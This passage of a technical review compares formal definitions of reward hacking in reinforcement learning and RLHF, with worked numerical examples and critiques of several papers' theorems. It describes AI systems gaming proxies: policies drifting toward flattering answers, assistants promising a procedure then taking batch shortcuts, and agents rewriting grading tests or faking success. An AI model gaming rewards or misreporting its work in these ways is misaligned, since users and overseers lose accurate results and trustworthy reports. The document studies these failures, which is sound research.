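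Ordinary reward models fit this definition easily. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that if a reward model's mean squared error on the reference policy's behaviour is at most ε times the variance of the true reward, its correlation with the true reward is at least 1 − ε.

Human comparisons in RLHF don't determine the offset in each prompt's scores, which complicates the definition. Suppose two prompts have two responses each, and all four prompt-response pairs are equally likely. The true rewards are 0 and 1 for the first prompt and 10 and 11 for the second, while the reward model gives 10 and 11 for the first and 0 and 1 for the second. It ranks the responses to each prompt perfectly, so optimising it gives the best possible policy. Yet its correlation with the true reward is −0.98, so it doesn't count as a proxy. Subtracting each reward's average for each prompt before computing the correlation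 would solve this.

### One pair of rewards, three verdicts

The result also depends on the reference policy. In the previous section's example, responses A, B and C had true rewards of 0, 3 and 2, and proxy rewards of 0, 2 and 3. The policy with the highest proxy return always gives C, so its true return is 2. The table applies the definition to these rewards with three reference policies.

| Reference probabilities of A, B, C | Correlation | True return of reference policy | Verdict |
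|---|---|---|---|
| 33%, 33%, 33% | 0.79 | 1.67 | Correlated proxy, not hackable |
| 10%, 45%, 45% | 0.43 | 2.25 | Correlated proxy, hackable |
| 2%, 49%, 49% | −0.33 | 2.45 | Not a correlated proxy |

In the first row, the true return rises and then falls under KL-penalized optimization, which Gao and colleagues would call overoptimization. Under the new definition, this is not hacking, because the final policy still beats the reference policy. With this choice of threshold, a developer can train well past the peak and lose true reward without meeting the definition of hacking.

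In the third row, full optimisation reduces true reward more than in the second row, yet it doesn't count as hacking because the correlation is negative. The reward model correctly scores A low but ranks B and C in the wrong order. Because the reference policy in this row rarely gives A, the correlation mostly reflects the error in ranking B and C.

A high correlation doesn't make a proxy safe to optimise fully either. The earlier reward model scored a million responses correctly except for one worthless response. Its correlation with the true reward was above 0.9999 when all responses were equally likely, yet its optimal policy always gave the worthless one. Almost any learned reward model probably gives its top score to some nonsensical text. If so, nearly all of them are hackable under this definition too. The definition is more informative about a particular trained policy, because it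 tests whether that policy beats the reference policy.

### What a correlation guarantees

The main theorem gives a lower bound on the change in true reward. It applies to any policy that never enters a state and takes an action there that the reference policy never would:

(J(π, R) − J(π_ref, R)) / σ_R ≥ (1/r) · [ (J(π, R̃) − J(π_ref, R̃)) / σ_R̃ − √((1 − r²) · χ²) ]

The left side is the gain in true reward over the reference policy, in standard deviations. The first term in the square brackets is the gain in proxy reward, measured the same way, and the second is a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the two occupancy measures, without the factor of one half that Huang and colleagues use, so for a single response it equals C(π) − 1. The factor 1 − r² is the share of the proxy's variance not explained by a linear relationship with the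 true reward. The proof applies the Cauchy–Schwarz argument used for coverage to that unexplained part.

Suppose r is 0.8 and a policy gains 0.9 standard deviations of proxy reward. If χ² is 1, the true reward must rise by at least 0.375 standard deviations. If χ² is 4, the bound is −0.375, so the true reward may have fallen. The bound guarantees a rise in true reward only if the proxy gain is large enough relative to how far the policy has moved from the reference policy.

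Despite the factor 1/r, the largest gain the bound can guarantee is smaller for weakly correlated proxies. The proxy gain cannot exceed √χ², so with χ² = 1 the bound is at most 0.5 when r is 0.8 and at most 0.21 when r is 0.4. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, derive a tighter bound by working out the worst true reward with a given correlation. Their bound raises the guaranteed gain in the first example from 0.375 to 0.46. They also note that the correlation does not constrain rewards where the reference policy never goes, which is why both bounds exclude policies that go there.

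Removing the constants from the bound gives a training objective:

maximise J(π, R̃) − λ · √χ², with λ = σ_R̃ · √(1 − r²)

The stronger the correlation, the weaker the penalty needs to be, and a proxy equal to twice the true reward needs no penalty. But developers do not know r, so in practice they have to search for λ.

The bound can be zero or negative for every policy, even when some policy improves both rewards. Laidlaw and colleagues construct such a problem for every r between 0 and 1. In these problems, part of the proxy's variation comes from differences between starting states, which correspond to prompts in RLHF. No policy can influence which prompts arrive, but this variation still affects the correlation and the scale of the rewards.

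### Penalising actions or occupancy

RLHF normally penalises differences between the probabilities that two policies give to their actions. The theorem instead concerns a penalty on differences between occupancy measures, which also reflect where those actions lead. The two penalties are equal for single-turn chat, where the episode ends after one response, and Laidlaw and colleagues prove this for a broad family of divergences that includes KL and chi-squared. For KL divergence, the penalties are also equal when each token counts as a separate action, because only one sequence of tokens leads to any given text.

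A small change in an agent's action probabilities can greatly change which states it occupies, because early actions affect later states. Suppose an agent starts in a good state and, at each step, has a 1% chance of taking an action that permanently traps it in a bad state. With a discount factor of 0.99, the bad state accounts for about 50% of its occupancy. Raising the chance to 2% increases this to 66%, although the KL divergence between the two action distributions is only 0.004 nats at each step.

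Laidlaw and colleagues use a similar environment to prove that, for any fixed penalty on the average divergence between actions, there is an environment where some policy improves the penalised objective but does worse than the reference policy. The proof chooses the discount factor after the penalty, so it does not rule out a penalty that grows with the length of the task. If the discounted KL divergences between actions are summed instead of averaged, the total is never smaller than the KL divergence between occupancy measures. In the example, the total is about 0.13 nats and the divergence between occupancy measures is about 0.06 nats.

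Occupancy measures are harder to work with because nobody can compute them directly in a large environment. Laidlaw and colleagues' method, Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO), trains a second network to distinguish the current policy's states and actions from the reference policy's. The network's output estimates the logarithm of the ratio between the two policies' occupancy measures, and ORPO subtracts a penalty based on that ratio from the proxy reward.

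### Five environments

They tested the definition and the penalties in simulators of traffic, a pandemic and insulin treatment, in a small grid world where a robot waters tomatoes, and in RLHF. In all five, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the reference policy, and optimising the proxy without a penalty pushed the true reward below the reference level. Three of the environments came from an earlier study of reward hacking, so hacking was expected there, and the result shows that the definition agrees with accepted examples.

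The table gives the median true reward over five random seeds, using the best type of penalty and the best coefficient in each case.

| Environment | Reference policy | No penalty | Best action penalty | Best occupancy penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −10.24 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
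| Tomato grid world | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |
| RLHF | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | Same penalty |

Occupancy penalties did best in all four environments where the two kinds of penalty differ. The gap was largest in insulin treatment, where the proxy emphasises the cost of insulin. A policy that gave only slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the reference policy's actions, but the patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range. KL divergence between occupancy measures gave the best result in the pandemic simulator, so chi-squared divergence was not always the better choice.

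The RLHF experiment optimised a 1.4-billion-parameter model against a 70-million-parameter proxy reward model and used an 8-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward. With the best coefficients, the true reward was 16.81 ± 0.27 under the KL penalty and 16.94 ± 0.07 under the chi-squared penalty (± standard deviation over seeds). The difference of 0.13 is smaller than the standard deviation of the KL runs, so these results do not show that the chi-squared penalty achieves a higher true reward.

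The results suggest that the chi-squared penalty is more reliable than the KL penalty. When GPT-4o-mini compared the trained policies with the reference policy, the five chi-squared runs had win rates from 52.0% to 54.0%. The KL runs ranged from 11.9% to 53.8%, because one hacked the reward. Across nine coefficients spanning a hundredfold range, policies trained with the chi-squared penalty beat the reference policy at five, and those trained with the KL penalty beat it at two.

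These comparisons use the true reward to pick the best coefficient, which a developer normally can't do. In the RLHF test, the true reward was itself only another reward model. Laidlaw and colleagues did not train a policy on it for comparison because they found that, with enough optimisation, a policy could hack it too.

### Two routes to a chi-squared penalty

Huang and colleagues had reached a chi-squared penalty by studying how regret falls as the number of comparisons grows. Laidlaw and colleagues take the proxy as given, whether a person wrote it or a model learned it, and include no term for the amount of data.

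Laidlaw and colleagues list three differences between their work and the other work. They study reward hacking in general instead of learning from preferences, use online reinforcement learning instead of a method like DPO, and test realistic environments, whereas they describe the other work as primarily theoretical. They also call the resemblance to offline reinforcement learning superficial, because the problem there is missing data and their problem is a wrong reward.

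In RLHF the two problems overlap. A learned reward is often wrong where data are missing, and the result on mean squared error implies that an accurate reward model is also a correlated proxy. A correlated proxy can still be inaccurate, because correlation ignores scale.

### A threshold at the peak

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* defines hacking relative to the best point on the curve instead of the reference policy. It concerns best-of-n and similar methods. Let θ be the setting that controls the strength of selection, such as n, and let f(θ) be the expected true reward. Raising θ must increase both the expected proxy reward and the KL divergence. Hacking occurs if there is a threshold θ† such that

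f(θ†) > f(θ) for every θ > θ†

The paper calls the largest such value the hacking threshold. "Largest" must be a mistake for "smallest", because every point beyond the peak on a falling curve also meets the condition.

This definition captures the decline that the correlated-proxy definition leaves out. With responses A, B and C equally likely, the expected true reward of best-of-n rises from 1.67 at n = 1 to 2.19 at n = 3, then falls towards 2. Hacking therefore begins after n = 3, although best-of-n never does worse than the reference policy. Whether hacking occurs now depends on the selection method as well as the two rewards.

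The paper's abstract calls the rise and fall inevitable for a broad class of methods, but its main theorem states only that f turns at most once, for any bounded, non-negative true reward. Even this weaker statement is false for some rewards. Suppose the average true reward of responses at proxy percentile u (from 0 to 1) is

36.1u − 64.1u² + 33.3u³

This is bounded and never negative. Under best-of-n, the expected true reward is 5.01 at n = 1, 5.34 at n = 2 and 5.02 at n = 10, then climbs back towards 5.30. The proof applies a result about sign changes to a function that varies with θ, but that result requires a fixed function. For best-of-n, the statement does hold if the average true reward changes direction at most once as the percentile increases.

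The practical method, HedgeTune, searches for the setting where the slope of f is zero. For best-of-n, with r(u) as the average true reward at percentile u, it solves

∫ r(u) · (1 + n · log u) · u^(n−1) du = 0, with u running from 0 to 1

In the paper's toy example, r(u) is proportional to u¹²(1 − u), so the true reward rises with the proxy until the proxy is near its maximum, then falls sharply. If the true reward is scaled so that the best response scores 1, best-of-n scores 0.19 at n = 1, peaks at 0.68 for n = 12 and 13, and drops to 0.27 at n = 100.

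HedgeTune can also tune soft best-of-n, which draws n responses and picks one at random, favouring those with higher proxy scores. A third option, best-of-Poisson, keeps the best of a random number of draws. When proxy scores are uniformly distributed, its KL divergence is within 0.007 nats of the minimum possible for the same expected proxy reward.

The researchers tested these methods with small proxies trained on labels from a gold reward model, following Coste and colleagues. Hacking was more pronounced when a quarter of the labels were wrong and when there were fewer comparisons. In runs where the gold score rose and then fell, soft best-of-n with a well-chosen setting matched the peak of best-of-n and stayed nearly level as n increased. In some other runs, the gold score fell from the start, and the best choice was not to optimise at all. Hedging therefore avoids the decline but does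 not raise the peak, and finding the right setting requires true reward scores for a sample of responses.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* cites Skalse et al. and Laidlaw et al. among earlier formulations of reward hacking but uses neither definition. Its own definition is closer to the curve that Gao et al. measured.

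## Do the definitions agree on a single worked example?

The definitions so far came with different examples, which makes it hard to see where they conflict. This section applies them all to one invented case. A user asks whether a business plan is sound, and the model has three possible responses.

| Response | Reference probability | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
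| Vague | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Flattering | 0.02 | 0.4 | 1.0 |

The reward model correctly scores the careful response 0.3 above the vague one. Its only mistake is to score the flattering response 0.3 above the careful one, when it should be 0.5 below. Such a mistake could easily go uncorrected in training, because if people compare pairs of responses drawn from the reference policy, only about 4% of comparisons include the flattering response.

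### A small overoptimization curve

The optimal policy under a KL penalty multiplies each reference probability by exp(proxy reward / β) and rescales the results to sum to 1. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, calls this operation exponential tilting and argues that it can amplify errors in a misaligned learned reward. In this example, increasing the tilt first improves the policy and then makes it worse.

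| β | Careful | Vague | Flattering | Proxy return | True return | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 49.0% | 49.0% | 2.0% | 0.559 | 0.743 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 61.6% | 33.8% | 4.6% | 0.612 | 0.776 | 0.05 |
| 0.3 | 67.6% | 24.9% | 7.5% | 0.648 | 0.788 | 0.15 |
| 0.2 | 71.1% | 15.9% | 13.0% | 0.691 | 0.787 | 0.33 |
| 0.1 | 53.5% | 2.7% | 43.8% | 0.824 | 0.673 | 1.32 |
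| Towards 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 1.000 | 0.400 | 3.91 |

The true return peaks at 0.790 when β is about 0.24, and it drops below the reference level once β is less than about 0.13. Tilting multiplies both the odds of careful against vague and the odds of flattering against careful by e^(0.3/β). Flattery starts out so rare that the shift from vague to careful responses matters more at first. By β = 0.1 the factor is about 20, hardly any vague responses are left to replace, and flattery is nearly as common as careful advice.

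Best-of-n gives a different curve because it uses only the ranking. Its expected true reward is 0.4 + 0.5 · 0.98ⁿ − 0.3 · 0.49ⁿ, which peaks at 0.844 for n = 4 and is below the reference level from n = 19 onwards. The best attainable result therefore depends on the optimisation method, even with the same two rewards and the same reference policy.

### The verdicts

| Definition | Question it answers | Verdict |
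|---|---|---|
| Hackable pair, all policies | Can any change of policy raise one return and lower the other? | Yes |
| Hackable pair, reference and β = 0.3 policies only | Do the rewards rank these two policies in opposite orders? | No |
| Correlated proxy | Do the rewards correlate on the reference policy's responses? | Yes, 0.75 |
| Hackable correlated proxy | Does full optimisation of such a proxy end below the reference policy? | Yes, 0.4 against 0.743 |
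| Projected angle | How far apart are the rewards if every response counts equally? | 113° |
| Drop height, starting from the reference policy | How much true return is lost between the peak and full optimisation? | 0.39, or 0.78 after normalising |
| Coverage coefficient | How well do reference data represent a given policy? | About 2 for always careful, 50 for always flattering |
| Heavy-tailed reward | Are extreme proxy rewards common enough to defeat a KL penalty? | No |

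The first two verdicts use Skalse and colleagues' definition and differ only in the set of policies. Lowering β from 0.3 to 0.1 raises the proxy return and lowers the true return, so the pair is hackable over all policies. Both returns rise from the reference policy to the β = 0.3 policy and keep rising until β = 0.24, so the pair is unhackable on that whole stretch of the path.

Whether two rewards are hackable on a set of only two policies tells us little, however. If the two policies differ in value under each reward, "unhackable" just means that the same policy is better under both. Bhamidipaty and colleagues' correction to Theorem 2 excludes sets of only two policies.

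The correlation of 0.75 suggests a good proxy, but the projected angle is above 90°, which means that the rewards point in broadly opposite directions. The two measures differ because flattery has a weight of 2% in the correlation and a third in the angle. If the reference policy gave all three responses equally often, the correlation would equal the cosine of the angle, −0.40.

Karwowski and colleagues also start their optimisation from that uniform policy. On their path, the true return falls immediately from 0.633 towards 0.4, a normalised drop of 0.47. This drop occurs with no initial rise, so they are not quite right to say that the drop is above zero only if the two returns are correlated at first and anti-correlated later.

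In this example, Laidlaw and colleagues' bound on the true return is close to the actual result. At β = 0.3 it guarantees a gain of at least 0.035 over the reference policy, and the actual gain is 0.045. At β = 0.1 it allows a loss of up to 0.075, and the actual loss is 0.070. If a developer knew the correlation and used the penalty the theorem suggests, the best policy would give the careful answer about 90% of the time, the flattering answer about 10% of the time, and never the vague one. Its true return would be 0.85, higher than that of any KL-penalised policy.

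The coverage coefficients show how much harder it is to learn about flattery. In Huang and colleagues' terms, a guarantee that covers every policy must use a coefficient of 50, while a guarantee relative to the always-careful policy needs only about 2. Under the usual square-root bounds, the first guarantee takes about 25 times as many comparisons. Measured relative to the careful and vague responses, the reward model's error is 0.8 on flattery and zero elsewhere. Its root-mean-square under the reference policy is 0.113, and multiplying that by √50 gives 0.8, the error of a policy that always flatters.

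Heavy tails are not involved, because no proxy reward exceeds 1. With a KL divergence of 0.15 nats, no policy can earn a proxy return above about 0.648. Strong optimisation still leaves the true reward no higher than at the start, the outcome that Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic Goodhart. This happens because the error, although bounded, is on the worst response.

### Changing one thing at a time

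The next table repeats the calculation with three changes to the original example, each made on its own: a higher true reward for flattery, a lower proxy reward for flattery, and a reference policy that gives each response a third of the time.

| | Original | True reward of flattery 0.76 | Proxy reward of flattery 0.65 | Equal reference probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference true return | 0.743 | 0.750 | 0.743 | 0.633 |
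| Peak true return | 0.790 | 0.843 | 0.900 | 0.633 |
| True return under full optimisation | 0.400 | 0.760 | 0.900 | 0.400 |
| Hackable over all policies | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Correlation | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.92 | −0.40 |
| Hackable correlated proxy | Yes | No | No | No |
| Projected angle | 113° | 58° | 74° | 113° |
| Normalised drop from the reference policy | 0.78 | 0.28 | 0 | 0.47 |
| Coverage coefficient of always flattering | 50 | 50 | 50 | 3 |

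If flattery has a true reward of 0.76, slightly above the reference policy's average, the true return still peaks, now near β = 0.14, and then declines. Gao and colleagues would still call this overoptimization. But the final policy's true return is 0.01 higher than the reference policy's, which is enough to make the correlated proxy unhackable.

The same change reverses the result under the 2022 definition if the policy set contains only the reference policy and the policy with the highest proxy return. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* considers exactly this set, for which the 2022 definition and the correlated-proxy definition reduce to the same comparison of true returns.

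With a proxy reward of 0.65, flattery no longer has the top score. The reward model still wrongly ranks it above the vague response, but the optimal policy moves steadily towards always giving the careful response, and the true return never falls. The pair is still hackable, because switching from a policy that is careful 80% of the time and vague 20% to one that always flatters raises the proxy return from 0.64 to 0.65 and lowers the true return from 0.84 to 0.40. Skalse and colleagues' proposed approximate version, which ignores small losses, would still count this switch, although KL-penalised training never makes it. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) objects more generally that we cannot tell from hackability whether the policy obtained from the proxy does well or badly.

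When the reference policy gives each response the same probability, optimising the proxy lowers the true reward from the first step. Laidlaw and colleagues' definition doesn't count this as hacking, because the proxy and the true reward are again negatively correlated.

### Which definitions imply which

With a single prompt, every policy allowed, and neither reward constant, a pair of rewards is hackable exactly when its projected angle is above zero. Most of the other implications between the definitions hold in only one direction.

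If true return drops along the KL-penalised path, the proxy and true rewards are a hackable pair. Proxy return rises as β falls, so for any two policies on the declining part of the curve, the one with the higher proxy return has the lower true return. The converse does not hold, because when flattery has a proxy reward of 0.65, the pair is hackable but true return doesn't drop along the path.

A hackable correlated proxy implies a drop in true return along the same path, provided that a single response has the highest proxy reward. The path starts at the reference policy and ends at a policy with a lower true return, so the true return must fall somewhere along it. However, a drop does not imply a hackable correlated proxy. If the true reward for flattery is 0.76, the true return drops but the final policy stays above the reference level. If the reference probabilities are equal, the true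 return drops but the proxy does not count as correlated.

A hackable correlated proxy is therefore also hackable in the 2022 sense, at least when there is only one prompt. With several prompts, it may not be. Suppose two prompts are equally likely, and the reference policy chooses evenly between two responses to each. The true rewards are 0 and 1 for the first prompt and 10 and 11 for the second. The reward model gives 0 to both responses to the first prompt and 1 to both responses to the second.

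The correlation is 0.995, but it comes entirely from the difference between prompts. No policy can change the proxy return, so there is no reversal and the pair is unhackable in the 2022 sense. Every policy is also optimal for the proxy, including one that always gives the worse response and earns a true return of 5 instead of the reference policy's 5.5. Laidlaw and colleagues' definition requires only one such policy, so the correlated proxy is hackable under it. Hackability under their definition implies hackability in the 2022 sense whenever the reference policy does not already maximise the proxy return.

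Poor coverage is neither necessary nor sufficient for hackability. If the reward model matched the true reward exactly, the coefficient for flattery would still be 50, but the pair would be unhackable. If the reference probabilities were equal, no policy would have a coefficient above 3, yet the true return would still fall from the start. Coverage only limits how far an error can grow, and here the root-mean-square error is already 0.46.

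The original example shows that overoptimization can occur without heavy tails. Heavy tails are also not sufficient for hackability. If the true reward is heavy-tailed and the proxy equals it exactly, a policy can gain a great deal of proxy reward with almost no KL divergence, and the true reward rises by the same amount.

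## Who uses the original definition in proofs, and why do others not?

Most papers on overoptimization that mention the 2022 definition only cite it or argue against it. The papers that use it in a theorem are mostly about related problems. Moya, Thornley and Lin build on it for rewards from automated checks, and others have used it for planning with learned models, for repairing hand-written rewards and, with less success, for RLHF.

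### Learned models of the world

An agent that cannot try every plan for real may learn a model that predicts the next state, then search for a good policy inside that model. Bhamidipaty and colleagues define a failure of such planning by taking the 2022 definition and replacing the two reward functions with two transition models, which give the probability of each next state. Transition models T and T′ are exploitable relative to a set of policies if the set contains π and π′ such that

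J_T(π) > J_T(π′) and J_T′(π) < J_T′(π′)

Suppose a delivery robot arrives 80% of the time by the main road and 60% of the time by a shortcut, but its learned model predicts 85% for the main road and 90% for the shortcut. If the robot plans with this model, it chooses the shortcut, which is actually the worse route.

Their main theorem shows that if a policy set contains an open set, any two transition models that are non-trivial and not equivalent on that policy set are exploitable. Nearly every imperfect model is therefore exploitable, just as nearly every imperfect reward is hackable.

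The 2022 proof does not carry over, because expected return is linear in the rewards but not in the transition probabilities. Bhamidipaty and colleagues instead examine how the two returns change around each policy. A small policy change that raises one return and lowers the other is already a reversal. If no policy in the open set allows such a change, the two returns rise in the same direction throughout the set. This agreement extends to every policy because a return is a ratio of two polynomials in the policy's action probabilities and so, like a linear function, cannot be flat in one region and rise in another. The argument also covers two reward functions in one environment, and the 2022 theorem is a corollary.

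The parallel between rewards and transition models does not extend to finite policy sets. Almost every finite policy set allows a non-trivial unhackable reward that is not equivalent to the original, but Bhamidipaty and colleagues give a counterexample to the matching claim for transition models.

They also prove that one can turn any exploitable pair of models into a hackable pair of rewards. This result is weaker than it sounds because it needs only some second reward function that reverses one ranking, and the negative of the original reward always does that.

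More useful is a relaxed definition, which counts a reversal only if both gaps in return exceed some ε. Skalse and colleagues had left a relaxation of this kind to future work. If both gaps exceed ε, then for at least one of the two policies, the two models must disagree about the return by more than ε. With rewards between 0 and 1, that disagreement is at most

δH(H − 1) / (1 + δ(H − 1)), where H = 1/(1 − γ)

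Here δ is the largest total variation distance between the two models' predictions for any state and action, and H is the effective planning horizon. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, no reversal can exceed 0.83, out of a maximum return of 10. With γ = 0.99, the limit rises to about 50, out of a maximum return of 100. Solving for H gives the longest horizon at which a model is safe for a chosen ε.

Single-turn RLHF ends after one response, so a transition model has no effect on the return and the policy cannot exploit it. The theorem matters for agents that plan over many steps.

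### Unhackable on two policies

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* adds a learned correction to a human-written reward. In each round, the researchers train a policy on the corrected reward, collect preferences between its trajectories and those of a reference policy, and refit the correction.

They prove that if a round leaves the trained policy unchanged, that policy's true return is at least as high as the reference policy's. The theorem assumes that preferences are noiseless and depend on regret, the reward lost by taking a trajectory's actions instead of optimal ones. It also assumes that people compare every trajectory of one policy with every trajectory of the other, and that the corrected reward matches all their preferences.

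The trained policy is optimal under the corrected reward, so its trajectories have zero regret under that reward and never rank below those of the reference policy. Because the corrected reward agrees with people's answers, each of these trajectories also has a true regret no higher than that of any reference trajectory. Averaging over trajectories shows that the trained policy's true return is at least as high as the reference policy's.

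Write r̂ for the corrected reward, r for the true reward and π̂ for the trained policy. Then

J(π̂, r̂) ≥ J(π_ref, r̂) and J(π̂, r) ≥ J(π_ref, r)

The first inequality holds because π̂ is optimal for r̂, and the second is the theorem. Together they rule out a reversal, so r̂ and r are unhackable relative to the set {π̂, π_ref}. The second inequality also gives another corollary, that r̂ is unhackable as Laidlaw and colleagues define it. Both corollaries use a definition to restate what the theorem already establishes, and the theorem itself doesn't depend on either definition.

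A certificate for two policies does not cover the policies that further training would produce. Training on the repaired reward for longer than during repair eventually made performance worse in the insulin simulator, but did no harm in the traffic and pandemic simulators. The simulated preferences in these experiments were also noisy and based on return instead of regret, so the theorem's assumptions did not hold. The method still performed better than the reference policy in all four test environments.

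### A theorem about broken promises

*The Compliance Gap* (Shin, 2026) applies the definition to RLHF itself. It studies assistants that agree to follow a procedure and then do something else. For example, an assistant might promise to open fifty files one at a time, then process them all with a single batch command. The compliance gap is the share of sessions in which the assistant promises to follow the procedure, minus the share in which it does so according to its command log.

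Shin claims as a theorem that the expected gap is positive if training rewards only text, users care only about behaviour, and behaviour varies for a given text, but the proof does not establish this.

Shin first tries to show that the text reward and the user's utility are a hackable pair. Shin supposes that they are unhackable and infers that utility must be a function of the text reward. This inference doesn't account for ties. A constant text reward is unhackable with respect to every utility function, but it doesn't determine the user's utility.

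Skalse and colleagues' Theorem 1 could repair this step. Suppose the assistant can combine any text with any commands and can randomise freely, and neither the text reward nor the utility is constant. The reward depends only on the text and the utility only on the commands, so they cannot be equivalent, and the theorem implies that they are hackable.

Shin then keeps the text fixed and replaces the shortcut with the requested procedure, to show that there is a better policy with the same reward. But in the paper's notation, the text and environment together determine the behaviour, so no policy can make that replacement. Letting the policy choose its commands separately from its text would also fix this.

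The serious problem is the step from a better policy to a positive gap. Shin asserts that the trained policy will promise compliance and take shortcuts, but the assumptions don't imply this. Suppose the assistant always promises to read the files one at a time and always does so, in an order that depends on the environment, and users slightly prefer one order. Then all three assumptions hold, but the gap is zero. A valid theorem would need a further assumption, for example that training favours behaviour with fewer commands. Most of what Shin attributes to hackability would then come from that assumption.

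Shin also calls the gap an instance of regressional Goodhart, citing Manheim and Garrabrant, although the argument does not involve noise in a measurement.

The experiments are separate from the proof. In the default condition, six models read none of the files individually in any of 60 sessions. When Shin removed the batch tools in another experiment, the average compliance rate rose from zero to about 75%. On a task that required recording a reason for each decision, compliance averaged 97%. The gap therefore depends heavily on the task and the available tools, and the theorem doesn't predict the effect of either.

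### How much information a safe reward needs

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, cite the definitions of Skalse et al. and Laidlaw et al. in one sentence, then build their own framework. They ask how much a designer must communicate about the true reward before a very capable agent can safely maximise a proxy.

They call the outcome catastrophic if the agent's expected true reward falls below a threshold V†. This threshold is no higher than what the best policy could earn without any information about the environment or the true reward. To stay above it, the proxy must carry at least this much information about the true reward:

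(1/p) · KL(V† ‖ v)

Here p is the highest average probability with which a capable agent could bring about any one specific outcome, and v is slightly above the expected true reward from optimising an arbitrary reward function. The KL term compares two coins that land heads with probabilities V† and v.

With V† = 0.5, v = 0.001 and p equal to one in a million, the proxy needs about four million bits. One human choice between two responses supplies at most one bit, so this would take at least that many comparisons, unless pretraining has already given the reward model a good deal of information about human preferences. Marklund and colleagues expect the requirement to be far larger for a real coding agent, although nobody has measured p or v for one. Their proof assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so information about one outcome's reward reveals nothing about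 the others. A second version allows groups of outcomes that share the same reward.

Hackability would not help to prove this bound, which concerns the value of the policy that the agent chooses.

Marklund and colleagues prove a result relevant to the question Skalse and colleagues left open about limited optimisation of a hackable proxy. They penalise the agent's KL divergence from a mixture of the best uninformed policies. If those policies sometimes differ in true value, then for any positive limit on information, some proxy within that limit, combined with some penalty strength, beats the uninformed baseline. The theorem doesn't show how to find the proxy or the penalty strength.

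In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, the same three researchers criticize earlier definitions because hackability does not show whether the resulting policy helps or harms. They also note that Laidlaw and colleagues compare a policy with only one reference, which can distinguish worse from better but not slightly worse from disastrous.

Their alternative uses two reference values. The baseline value B is the value attained if nobody deploys the agent, and the orthogonal value O is the value of a simple course of events unrelated to what people want. A policy's value V is η-catastrophic if

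V ≤ η · O + (1 − η) · B

In their grid-world example, B is about 7.8 and O is zero, so any value of 3.9 or less is 0.5-catastrophic. Hackability depends only on the order of returns, so it cannot provide such a scale.

### Passing citations and forbidden acts

Surveys often cite the 2022 paper as a source for vocabulary. Wang and colleagues, who survey reward hacking in large models, cite it for the term "reward gaming" and for the formalisation that they misdescribe. They explain hacking as a result of compression, in which a reward model reduces many qualities to one score, so a valid proof and a fabricated one may score the same. Skalse and colleagues analysed proxies that similarly give different policies the same value, which they call simplifications, but the survey's account of compression does not use their results.

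Wang and colleagues instead classify hacks by what the policy exploits. It may exploit surface features (such as length), shortcuts that lead to a correct answer without sound reasoning, weaknesses of the judge, or the environment itself, for instance by rewriting the tests that grade its code.

Work on agents often identifies hacks one case at a time. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising behaviour by AI systems, including 16 newly documented by the scientists involved. It distinguishes systems that meet the literal requirements of a task without solving it as intended from systems that break the constraints of their training environment. In one case, an agent sought out drug-induced hallucinations inside a video game to fake success.

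Someone can often identify a broken constraint in a single run. Shin's experiments also rely on this, although the same paper contains a theorem about hackability. Shin scores a session by checking the log for individual file reads and batch commands, without estimating any policy's expected return.

Definitions based on acts are practical for agents, whose commands leave records, but they miss harm that breaks no rule. Dharna and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot rewarded for reducing visible clutter, which might hide things in the wrong cabinets. A list of forbidden acts would miss this unless someone had thought to include it. Comparing returns would catch it if the true reward gave credit for putting things where they belong.

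### Testing the explanations

Papers seldom explain why they leave a definition out, so there is little direct evidence about why others did not use the 2022 definition. Citation counts would not answer the question either, because a passing mention in a survey counts the same as a use in a proof. Most of the evidence comes from what researchers wanted to find out and which tools they chose.

Of the possible reasons others don't use the original definition, its strictness has the most explicit support. Skalse and colleagues concede that the definition is strict, both Laidlaw and colleagues and Aouad and colleagues object to its strictness, and even Bhamidipaty and colleagues call the original and their own notion "binary and restrictive". But strictness cannot be the whole explanation, because anyone could have relaxed the definition by adding an ε, as Bhamidipaty and colleagues did.

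That relaxation also helps test the complaint that hackability gives researchers nothing to measure, because it assigns a pair of rewards a number, the size of the largest reversal they allow. In the earlier business-plan example, consider a policy that gives careful advice two-thirds of the time and vague advice otherwise. Switching from it to constant flattery raises the proxy return from 0.6 to 1.0 and lowers the true return from 0.8 to 0.4. No other switch raises the proxy return and lowers the true return by more than 0.4 each, so the pair is safe only if the designer tolerates reversals of 0.4.

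Lowering the proxy reward for flattery from 1.0 to 0.65 shrinks the largest reversal to 0.225 but does not eliminate it, even though KL-penalised training on this proxy never reduces the true return. Even a graded version of hackability would therefore fail to predict the curves that experimenters measure, because it includes switches that training never makes. The definition's omission of the optimisation path matters more than its lack of a scale.

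The difference in setting is a weaker explanation. Skalse and colleagues wrote for general decision processes, but single-turn RLHF is a special case, and Laidlaw and colleagues moved between the two without difficulty. Research community may still influence who uses the definition. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback* explicitly sets language models aside to study sequential decisions, and Bhamidipaty and colleagues study world models. Researchers in those fields already use the notation of the 2022 paper.

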